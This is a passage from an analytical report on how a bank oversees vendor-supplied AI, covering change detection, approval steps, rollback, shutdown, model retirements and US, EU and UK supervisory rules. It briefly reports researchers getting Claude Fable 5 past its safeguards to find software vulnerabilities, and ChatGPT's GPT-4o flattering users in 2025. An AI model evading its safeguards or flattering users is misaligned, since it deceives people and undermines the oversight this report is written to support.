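A bank that detects a change still has to find out whether it matters. Log-probability tracking does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, because any of them can alter the outputs. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 changes, and one of them, at the host Chutes, was probably superficial. The text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a small revision to how the software splits text into tokens.

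Harmful changes can also go undetected. A new filter that acts only on questions about debt would probably not change the reply to "x". Chauvin and colleagues note that a vendor could save computing power at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, which would shorten answers without affecting their first token. A monitor that calls the model directly also misses changes in the software around the model, such as the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026.

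Still, a bank can use a lightweight monitor to decide when to run its time-consuming tests. Checking 1,140 answers every month would take about 680 hours a year. Checking the full set four times a year, and once more after an alarm, would take about 285 hours. One extra round a year is a reasonable guess, since the endpoints in the log-probability study changed slightly less than once a year on average. The bank would have to rely on the four scheduled rounds to detect any changes the monitor missed.

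### Testing a different surface from the one people use

A careful test can still give the wrong answer if the tester reaches the model by a different route from the people who rely on it. In 2024, testers put election questions to Meta's model Llama 2. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta objected that Llama 2 was for developers and was "not what the public would use". Meta said it had sent the same prompts to its chatbot, Meta AI, and most answers directed users to resources for finding information from state election authorities.

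That is a fair defence if the question is what voters see in Meta's own product. But it should worry a firm that builds on the developer interface, because the firm gets the model without the safeguards the vendor cites, so it has to supply its own. It may not get much help doing so. Meta referred developers to its guide to responsible use of Llama 2, but Proof News found that the guide did not mention elections.

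Testers can settle such an objection by putting the same questions to the model through both the developer interface and the chat application. If the model gave wrong answers a third of the time through the developer interface and a tenth of the time in the chat application, the formula above shows that about 45 questions on each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

A vendor's own tests may also not measure what the customer needs. Anthropic used 600 election prompts to test whether Claude helped with legitimate requests and declined harmful ones. A model could pass every one and still give a voter the wrong deadline. Similarly, a published safety score does not measure how often the bank's assistant will quote the wrong credit score.

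The bank's customers reach Claude through Salesforce's software, so neither Anthropic's chat application nor its API would show the bank what customers see. The bank has to test the assistant its customers use, with the same templates, help articles and filters. Salesforce's testing tool is convenient for large sets of questions, but the bank would have to confirm that the tool uses the same model and settings as the live service. The bank can check this by asking some of the same questions through the chat window on its website, from a test account that looks like any other customer's.

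## What can a firm override, roll back or stop?

Once the bank has confirmed a fault through its own chat window, it can correct a single output, change how the assistant behaves, have an employee approve actions in advance, return to an earlier version, or switch the assistant off. Whether it needs the vendor's help depends on which response it chooses and how it obtained the AI.

| Intervention | Assistant inside purchased software | Model called from the bank's own program |
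|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | Alone, but only afterwards if an agent has already sent it | Alone |
| Change the behaviour | Through the vendor's settings | Alone for its own instructions; through the vendor for the model itself |
| Require approval for an action | Needs a vendor feature, unless the bank's own systems carry out the action | Alone |
| Return to an earlier version | Only its own templates and articles | A snapshot, while the vendor still offers it |
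| Switch off | Alone | Alone |

### Corrections and changes

A wrong answer is easy to correct if somebody reads it before it goes out. If an agent has told two hundred customers the wrong minimum credit score, the bank has to find those conversations in its records and write to each customer. Actions are harder to correct than answers. An employee can move a payslip that the loan agent filed under the wrong applicant, but the bank may not get back money it lent because of a wrong income figure.

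To stop a fault from recurring, the bank has to change the assistant's behaviour. The bank can rewrite its instructions to the assistant at any time, but other methods depend on the vendor, which can withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, used to let any customer fine-tune its models through a self-service tool. In May 2026 it closed the tool to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new training either. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model.

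Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting from Claude 4.7 and later models. According to its *Model deprecations*, a request that changes the setting from its default now returns an error. Customers therefore can't use B3IT on those models, at least in its standard form, which needs a temperature of zero.

Customers sometimes gain control when a vendor withdraws a feature. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored prompts on its servers, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. A bank that did so can keep dated copies and restore an old prompt without OpenAI's help.

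### Approval before an action

Suppose the loan agent checks payslips and marks applications as ready for payment, and the bank wants an employee to approve each one first. In purchased software, the agent pauses for approval only if the vendor has built that step. Firms that write their own agents have more freedom. Since 29 September 2026, agents built on OpenAI's programming interface have been able to work in a browser that OpenAI hosts, while the customer's own application handles sign-in and approves access to websites. Approving a website doesn't mean approving every action the agent takes there, so a bank that wants an employee to check each submitted form would probably have to build that step.

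The bank can also put the approval step in the system that carries out the action. If its loan software releases money only after an employee signs off, the agent can't bypass that check, and no update to the agent can remove it. The bank can set this up itself, even if the vendor offers no approval feature.

Approval takes a lot of staff time. If the agent handles 600 files a day and an employee needs three minutes to review each, the bank needs 30 hours of work a day, or about four people. With that many files, employees may soon start approving them without reading them.

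If the payslip doesn't match the stated income in a tenth of the files, and the bank sent staff only those, the work would fall to three hours. The agent should not choose the files, because the bank is worried that the agent may stop comparing the figures. A few lines of ordinary code can compare them and will not change when the model does, though the code still depends on whatever reads the income from the payslip.

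### Going back to an earlier version

A bank that buys an AI assistant can restore its own templates, help articles and agent instructions if it kept copies, but not the vendor's earlier filters or hidden instructions. When ChatGPT's GPT-4o model began flattering users in April 2025, they had to wait for OpenAI to restore the previous version.

A bank that calls a model from its own program can go back to the previous snapshot while the vendor still offers it. However, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a Legacy period before a model's end date on Amazon Bedrock, when new customers cannot start using the model and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. A bank that keeps an old model only as a fallback could easily leave it unused for that long, but it can avoid this by including the model in its regular tests. The model's developer may also raise the price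 after the first three months of the Legacy period.

Rolling back to an old version does not undo what the new one did. If the new version accepted unchecked payslips for two weeks, somebody still has to reopen those applications.

### Switching off

Switching the system off is the most readily available override because the bank can do it without a vendor feature and without knowing what caused the fault. It can remove the chat window from its website or cancel the credentials its program uses to reach the model.

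Switching the assistant off is often the hardest override to use because someone else then has to do its work. Suppose a bank's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, or about 333 a day, and an employee can handle 75 a day. Without the assistant, the bank would need five people on duty. If it has kept only two, just over 180 conversations a day would go unanswered.

Banks are most likely to cut or reassign staff when an assistant works well, so a long period without faults can make it harder to switch the assistant off. The remaining employees also get out of practice, and new ones may never have done the job without it. A manager who suspects a fault but isn't sure then has a strong reason to delay switching it off.

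Partial stops are easier to use. The bank can stop the assistant from answering questions about credit scores and leave the rest running, or let the loan agent collect documents but not mark applications as ready. The bank has to prepare these options in advance.

An agent also needs a safe way to stop halfway through a task. If the bank stops the agent after it has thanked an applicant for a payslip but before it has saved the file, the applicant will think the application is complete. The bank therefore needs its own record of each finished step, so that an employee can take over.

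### Retirement as the vendor's override

When a vendor retires a model, it overrides its customers' decision to keep using that model. Customers do not choose the date or, in some products, the replacement, so the length of notice matters a great deal.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. All six retirement notices it issued from December 2025 to November 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, whereas customers using Claude 2 had six months in 2025. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, which gives a bank more time to plan than the notice does.

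OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three months' for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was "without required notice". The complaint seems justified unless OpenAI counts these models as specialised variants or had a safety or compliance reason. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so that they can use a model after its shutdown date.

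The cloud platforms set their own terms. In mid-2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for generally available OpenAI models on Azure. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models added to Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and 45 days for others. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms, including the exception for safety and compliance, so a bank gets no extra protection by using it through AWS.

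Access to the same model can therefore end at different times on different platforms. Bedrock kept Claude 3 Haiku available for months after Anthropic retired it, and until November in several regions. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave an August retirement date.

| Where customers used Claude 3 Haiku | Start of notice or Legacy period | End date in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own interface | 19 February | 20 April | 60 days |
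| Google Cloud | 23 February | 23 August | Six months |
| Bedrock, nine commercial regions | 10 March | 10 September | Six months |
| Bedrock, Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore | 10 October | 13 November | 34 days |
| Bedrock, Zurich and São Paulo | 13 October | 13 November | 31 days |
| Bedrock, central Canada | 15 October | 27 November | 43 days |

AWS promises to keep a model in the Legacy state for at least six months, but the dates it lists for the last three rows allow about a month. Customers in those regions kept the model longest and could have expected its withdrawal, since AWS had already withdrawn it elsewhere. But a bank in Zurich that had relied on the six-month promise would have been unprepared.

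Software makers can give less notice of a model's removal than the model's developer. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that offers models from several companies. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has said it will not retire either before February 2027. A GitHub customer that relied on Anthropic's dates would have lost both models at least five months early. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept Sonnet 4.6, but business customers did not.

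Platforms also differ in what happens once a model is retired. Anthropic and AWS return an error when a program requests a retired model, which stops the service, but the bank finds out at once. Salesforce redirects requests to a newer model, so the assistant keeps answering and the bank may not notice that it is using a model it has never tested.

Sixty days is a tight deadline for a bank to switch models. Comparing the old model with its replacement takes two rounds of checking at about 57 hours each, or about three weeks in total for one employee. The bank also has to adjust its instructions and get the new model approved. It has to collect the old model's answers before the end date, because it cannot get them afterwards.

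Vendors retire governance features too. OpenAI gave customers about six months' notice that Evals, its tool for testing models, would end on 30 November 2026, and told them to move to a separate program called Promptfoo. A bank that kept its test questions only in Evals would have to move them out before it could test anything else.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Notice periods gave no protection when the US government ordered a withdrawal. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

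At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic told customers that its other models were unaffected and apologised for the disruption, but gave no date for the suspended models' return. Anthropic also said that it thought the order was a misunderstanding and that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

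Most customers could fall back on an older Claude model. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement listing Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as still available. GitHub had also left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, so a firm whose administrator had not turned it on lost nothing. But a firm that had fallen back on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's interface would have had to move again within three days, because both were retired there on 15 June, as scheduled.

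Some software vendors chose the fallback for their customers. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the move caused no downtime, and the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless the customer switched them back.

When LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, suspended Fable 5, it returned an error and told customers to pick another model. It blamed a "usage-policy matter" with its supplier, so the suspension may have been a separate event. One of the two replacements it suggested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired from its own interface in February.

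For a loan agent, returning an error is safer than automatically rerouting requests to another model, because a bank should not let a model it hasn't tested handle applications. Rerouting is probably fine for an assistant that answers questions about branch opening hours. A bank can choose between the two in its own program, but in purchased software the vendor may make that choice.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after 19 days without it. If the hypothetical bank had relied on Fable 5 with no substitute, about 3,500 customers would have been waiting by then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model returned with a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in the first three days therefore had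 to test it again, even though the model's name had not changed.

The episode is weak evidence of how much harm a sudden withdrawal can do, because few firms could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Nadia Kadhim, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, warned of possible "far reaching consequences" for European and British hospitals, energy providers and banks. Those consequences would be more likely if a government withdrew a model that firms had used for a year.

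Firms have little information for judging the risk of another withdrawal. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In early August, the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). It is therefore unclear even which models the framework covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A bank can reduce its exposure by waiting before it gives important work to a newly released frontier model, and by testing a fallback first.

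### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides human oversight of high-risk systems between the deployer and the provider. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act lists judging whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use, so the loan agent may well count as high-risk if its checks feed into that decision. The assistant that answers questions about credit cards probably doesn't count as high-risk.

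Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits, the oversight measures and how to collect and read its logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people disregard or reverse an output and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 has no provision for returning to an earlier version of the system.

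Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and suspend use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control.

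These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. It may be unclear whether a new model behind the same product counts as a significant change, since Abraham and Bucknall find that AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them.

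A bank can largely meet the letter of Article 26 even if the provider has built no suitable means of oversight. The bank has to assign staff to the oversight measures the provider identified and follow those measures, but a missing stop function is the provider's breach of Article 14. Even an employee with full authority to overrule the loan agent cannot use that authority if the agent's decisions take effect before anyone sees them.

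The bank can close that gap itself by requiring a sign-off in its loan software. It cannot produce logs that the vendor does not share, and the Act gives it little reason to ask for them because of the words "under their control". If the remaining gaps leave staff unable to catch a harmful decision, the bank should not use the system for loans. It can find this out beforehand, because the Act requires banks to assess how a credit-scoring system will affect people's rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight.

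The bank may also count as the provider. Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the bank bought a general assistant and instructed it to judge loan applications, the bank would probably have to design the oversight measures itself, and would need information from Salesforce and Anthropic to do so.

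## What do bank regulators expect when the vendor withholds access?

Suppose a bank asks its vendor how the filters around the model work and asks for notice before they change, and the vendor refuses both requests. The bank still has to answer to its supervisor for the loan agent.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issue two sets of guidance that apply to rented models. The guidance on model risk management covers whether a model works and whether the bank understands its limits. The guidance on third-party risk management covers how a bank chooses, contracts with, monitors and leaves a supplier. Since April 2026, however, the model risk guidance has excluded the kind of AI in the bank's assistant and loan agent.

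### What the model guidance asks of a vendor's model

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had designed and tested a product, and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. A bank that could not see the code was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others.

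The agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk management and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

In the new vendor section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies accept that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, because some of it may be proprietary. They still hold that the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data, conceptual soundness and performance. It also includes monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

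Suppose the bank also rents a conventional credit-scoring model, which SR 26-2 does cover. The bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without the vendor's help, but it cannot study development data that the vendor withholds. In that case, the agencies say that an outside party can do the validation, and that comparing the model with others may be more practical than reviewing its theory. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, provided that it pays more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and considers controls such as limits on use.

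Unannounced changes are harder to work around. The agencies expect the timing of validation to depend partly on how often and how much the model changes, but a bank doesn't know this if it receives no notice.

The new vendor section also omits SR 11-7's useful instructions to require development evidence from the vendor and to plan for the model's withdrawal. A bank can still do both, but it can no longer show the vendor a current US text on models that includes these instructions.

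### Effective challenge without access to the developers

Both versions of the guidance rely on "effective challenge". In SR 26-2 this means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. They need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation "to effect any change".

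A bank that builds its own scoring model can authorize its validators to send the model back to the developers if they find, for example, that it misjudges the income of seasonal workers, and to keep it out of use until the developers fix it. The developers of a vendor's model work for another company, where the bank's validators have no more say than any other customer.

The validator can still change how the bank uses the model. For the loan agent, that could mean narrowing its tasks, adding a check to the bank's own loan software, requiring an employee's approval or refusing to deploy the agent. It is reasonable to count such changes as effective challenge when the model is rented. This is probably the only workable reading, since a strict one would bar banks from renting any model they couldn't alter.

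A validator's challenge works only if the bank could manage without the model. If too few employees remain to take over the assistant's work, a validator who recommends switching it off will probably lose the argument. An examiner assessing whether challenge is effective would therefore learn more from a test of the bank's fallback than from its organisation chart.

### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

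This guidance does not formally apply to the assistant or the loan agent. Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for anything the document does not cover, but they do not describe which controls would be suitable.

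The assistant might fall outside SR 26-2 even without the footnote, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and the assistant answers in sentences. The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a mid-sized bank may have less than that.

As a result, the bank has more guidance for a conventional scoring model, which its own staff may understand well, than for a language model that none of them can inspect. There is a case for this, since advice about language models goes out of date quickly and some of the principles fit them badly. For example, few banks could assess the development data of a model trained on a large share of the public internet, even if the developer shared the data.

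In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow SR 26-2. The agencies may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But the OCC and the FDIC have made such action harder. On 27 August 2026 they issued a final rule that defines these practices and sets standards for Matters Requiring Attention, the formal notices used to tell a bank to correct a problem, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the regulators want examiners to focus on material financial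 risks instead of process and documentation.

If the bank has no record of which model its loan agent was using in March, an examiner could see that as only a documentation problem. It becomes a financial problem if the agent approved bad loans that month, and by then the bank may be unable to find out which model approved them.

### The supplier guidance, stage by stage

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in June 2023 as SR 23-4, applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another organisation, including one with a supplier of generative AI. The guidance is not legally binding, but a bank's duties to operate safely and soundly and to comply with the law are, and using a supplier does not reduce them.

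The agencies describe a life cycle that begins with planning. Before choosing a vendor, a bank considers whether it could oversee the work and how it would move the activity elsewhere. If a vendor won't describe its filters, the bank loses least by finding out at this stage, before it has built anything on the product.

Due diligence comes next. The agencies recognize that a supplier may not share the information a bank requests, or may not be allowed to. The bank should then record what is missing, understand the resulting risk and consider how to reduce it. It might find other information, add its own controls or monitoring, or choose another supplier. For the loan agent, the bank could record that it does not know how the filters work, test the agent with questions about debt and income, and have its own software compare the figures.

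The largest part of the guidance covers contract negotiation. The agencies list terms that a bank typically considers, including access to data, performance measures, audits, liability and notice. The notice clause covers significant strategic or operational changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors, changes in key staff and other initiatives that could affect the work. A stricter filter or a new default model would have to count as one of those other initiatives. The agencies seem to have been thinking of suppliers that reorganise occasionally rather than software that changes every week.

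A contract often gives the bank a right to audit the supplier, and generally provides for periodic independent audits of the supplier and its relevant subcontractors. In practice, an audit can mean reading a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls. Such a report might show whether one employee can edit a chatbot's hidden instructions alone, as happened at xAI, but it would not show how often the assistant quotes the wrong credit score. The agencies tell banks to consider whether a report's scope is relevant to the work.

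Subcontractors, such as AWS and Anthropic in the example, weaken the bank's control further because it has no direct relationship with them. The agencies suggest that a contract might require the supplier to notify the bank of new subcontractors or get its consent, and might let the bank leave without penalty if the supplier's subcontracting arrangements breach the contract. When ThoughtSpot's default moved from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud to Claude on Google's, the customer could easily have missed the release note, whereas a consent clause would have required the customer to approve or refuse the change.

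A mid-sized bank may not get any of these terms. The agencies recognise that a bank can have "limited negotiating power" and advise it to work out whether the contract still meets its needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the bank can look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate together with other banks.

After signing the contract, the bank monitors the supplier by reading its reports, meeting its staff and regularly testing the bank's own controls. Depending on the risk, it may also test the supplier's controls directly. The bank is supposed to have enough qualified staff for this, which is demanding if one round of checking answers takes 57 hours.

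The agencies recommend termination terms that include notice periods long enough for an orderly move without prohibitive cost, the return of the bank's data, and a right to leave without penalty if the bank's main federal regulator orders it to. They also mention escrow, in which a third party holds a product's source code and releases it if, for example, the supplier becomes insolvent. For a hosted model, the equivalent of source code would be the weights.

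Examiners review how a bank manages a vendor that withholds access. They can also examine the work the vendor does for the bank, which matters most when many banks share one vendor.

### The replacement proposed in September 2026

On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) proposed guidance to replace the 2023 text (Federal Register document 2026-18859). They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they finalize the replacement.

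Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a move away from detailed process. The proposal would replace the life cycle with four components: identifying and assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. It would also drop the lists of contract terms and monitoring factors, and banks would no longer need an extensive inventory of low-risk suppliers.

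The proposal also changes which relationships deserve the most attention. Under the 2023 guidance, a significant impact on customers can make an activity critical. The new "higher-risk" category covers relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or regulation, or has a material likelihood of happening and could materially harm the bank's financial condition.

The card assistant could be critical under the 2023 guidance because thousands of customers use it each month. Under the proposal, it probably would not be higher-risk unless a failure broke consumer law. The loan agent probably would be higher-risk, since lending law applies to its work. The new test also covers what happens if a relationship is "disrupted". That word fits an outage better than a silent update that leaves the assistant running but makes its answers worse.

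The proposal is more permissive when a vendor withholds information. A bank may decide that other factors compensate for what a vendor cannot share, and examiners would consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A departure from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. The bank would still be liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking activities.

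The agencies say people had read the 2023 guidance as discouraging newer suppliers. When they issued it, Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman said she could not support it and pointed out that the Fed's earlier guidance had come with practical aids and tools, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). A small bank may well struggle to apply a long list of considerations without help, but a shorter text with no list leaves the bank to work out the considerations itself.

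### The statement on core providers

On the same day, the agencies issued a joint statement on supervising community banks' core providers. According to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), the OCC had earlier defined core service providers as suppliers of the "comprehensive back-end applications and infrastructure" behind a bank's essential functions, such as payments processing, account management and customer relationship management.

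Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators believe core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The regulators want more supervisory oversight of these providers. They are acknowledging that some banks cannot get the information they need by asking for it, and that the supplier may be at fault.

It may not help the bank in the example, however. A software maker that runs a community bank's customer records might fit the OCC's definition, but a developer that supplies only the language model in that software fits it less well. A mid-sized bank may also be too large to count as a community bank.

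### What examiners may ask in 2026

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the name it has used for AI since an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework guides only OCC examiners, so a bank under another supervisor may face different questions.

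The framework classifies AI by what could go wrong, how much the bank delegates to it and how closely people oversee it, not by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft text. The loan agent would therefore deserve more scrutiny than the card assistant, even if both use the same version of Claude.

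Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) covers several topics that an examiner could ask the bank about.

| Topic | Possible question about the loan agent | Can the bank answer without the vendor's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | What may the agent do, and when must a person review its work? | Yes |
| Consequences | If it accepts a false payslip, can the bank reverse the result? | Yes |
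| Provenance | Which company's model does it use, and which version? | Only if the product records this |
| Material changes | What did the bank reassess after the last one? | Only for changes it knows about |
| Monitoring | Would the bank notice a rare but serious failure? | Partly |
| Human oversight | Can the person watching the agent actually stop it? | Yes |
| Resilience | Has the bank tested a suspension and a fallback? | Yes |

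The OCC accepts that banks may have to adapt their validation when they rely on third-party models or models that change continuously. It treats vendor risk management, like testing and audit, as a source of evidence that the bank's controls still work. If the vendor supplies no evidence, the bank will need to gather more itself.

The framework creates no duties. Banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Compliance officers still have good reason to read it, since examiners may draw their questions from it.

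### Contract terms in EU law

The European Union requires many of the terms that US regulators recommend. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks and other financial firms that buy information and communication technology (ICT) services. The definition covers digital and data services that a supplier provides continuously through ICT systems, so it includes a hosted model or an assistant sold as online software.

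Article 28 leaves the bank fully responsible for its legal obligations, as in the United States. The bank must keep a register of its ICT contracts and investigate suppliers before signing. It must also be able to end a contract in certain circumstances, including when its monitoring reveals something that could alter the supplier's performance, such as a material change. Article 29 requires the bank to consider how hard a supplier would be to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop the bank from monitoring the service.

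Article 30 sets out the contract itself. Every ICT contract must describe the service and its service levels, say where the supplier processes data, provide for the return of that data and state notice periods for termination. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. For those functions the contract must include:

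- precise performance targets, both quantitative and qualitative;
- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels;
- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator;
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank leaves.

DORA does not mention safety filters or hidden instructions. A bank with full audit rights could ask to see how a filter works, but the vendor could argue that disclosure would expose other customers to attack. Article 30 of DORA lets the bank and vendor agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. However, under a detailed 2024 rule, the bank cannot rely over time on certificates and audit reports alone.

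The notice clause requires the vendor to report developments that threaten the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime and response speed, the vendor may not have to report a new filter that makes the loan agent reject valid payslips. A bank can close this gap when it drafts the contract by adding a target for accuracy on an agreed set of test files, which would probably require the vendor to report such a change.

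DORA also covers the vendor's subcontractors. Under a 2025 regulation on subcontracting, a supplier that supports a critical or important function must give the bank advance notice of material changes to its subcontracting, and must wait to make them until the bank has approved or not objected. For the loan agent, this would cover a move from one model developer to another, but would not clearly cover a new model from the same developer.

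In July 2025 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates EU bank supervision, consulted on new third-party guidelines to replace its 2019 outsourcing guidelines. They cover services other than ICT, so they add little for a bank that buys an AI assistant directly. They matter more if the bank hires a call centre whose staff use an AI assistant to answer the bank's customers, because the bank is then buying customer service rather than ICT. It may have to ask the call centre whether AI is involved.

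### The UK approach

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published a statement on outsourcing in 2021. For a material outsourcing arrangement, the PRA expects a written contract with rights of access, audit and information, and a tested plan for leaving. A bank must notify the PRA before it enters into such an arrangement. If the vendor cannot or will not agree to terms that let the bank meet its regulatory obligations, the bank should also tell the PRA.

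Under that last expectation, the PRA learns of refusals that the US guidance does not ask banks to report. A US bank records the vendor's refusal in its own files, where an examiner might not see it. If twenty British banks each report that the same vendor refuses to give notice of changes, the PRA can tell that the problem is not one bank's poor negotiating.

The PRA's 2023 principles on model risk are also wider than SR 26-2 in that they define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, so they can cover a system that answers in sentences. Under the principles, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standard, and should validate its own use of the model. But the principles apply only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and many mid-sized banks don't have that permission.

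### May the bank go ahead?

Regulators' expectations depend on where the bank is and what the AI does. The table covers the case where the vendor will neither disclose its filters nor give notice of changes.

| | Credit-card assistant | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 guidance | Yes, after recording what is missing and adding checks | Yes, if the bank accepts the remaining risk and can still obey lending law |
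| US, 2026 proposal | Yes, probably with less analysis | Yes, probably as a higher-risk relationship |
| EU, DORA | Yes, if the contract has the basic terms | Not if the vendor also refuses notice of developments that threaten service levels |
| UK, PRA | Yes, with proportionate controls | Possibly, but the bank should tell the PRA about the refusal |

The table treats the loan agent as a critical or important function in the EU and as material outsourcing in the UK. The bank makes that judgement first, and has an incentive to understate the function's importance.

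Under the US guidance, the central question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the bank can estimate that risk. Suppose the assistant answers one question in each of its 10,000 monthly conversations and normally gets 2% wrong. If an unannounced change doubles that rate, customers receive 200 extra wrong answers a month. Without notice from the vendor, a bank that tests every three months would take about six weeks on average to notice the change, assuming the next round of tests detects it. By then, customers would have received about 300 extra wrong answers, or up to 600 if the change came just after a test.

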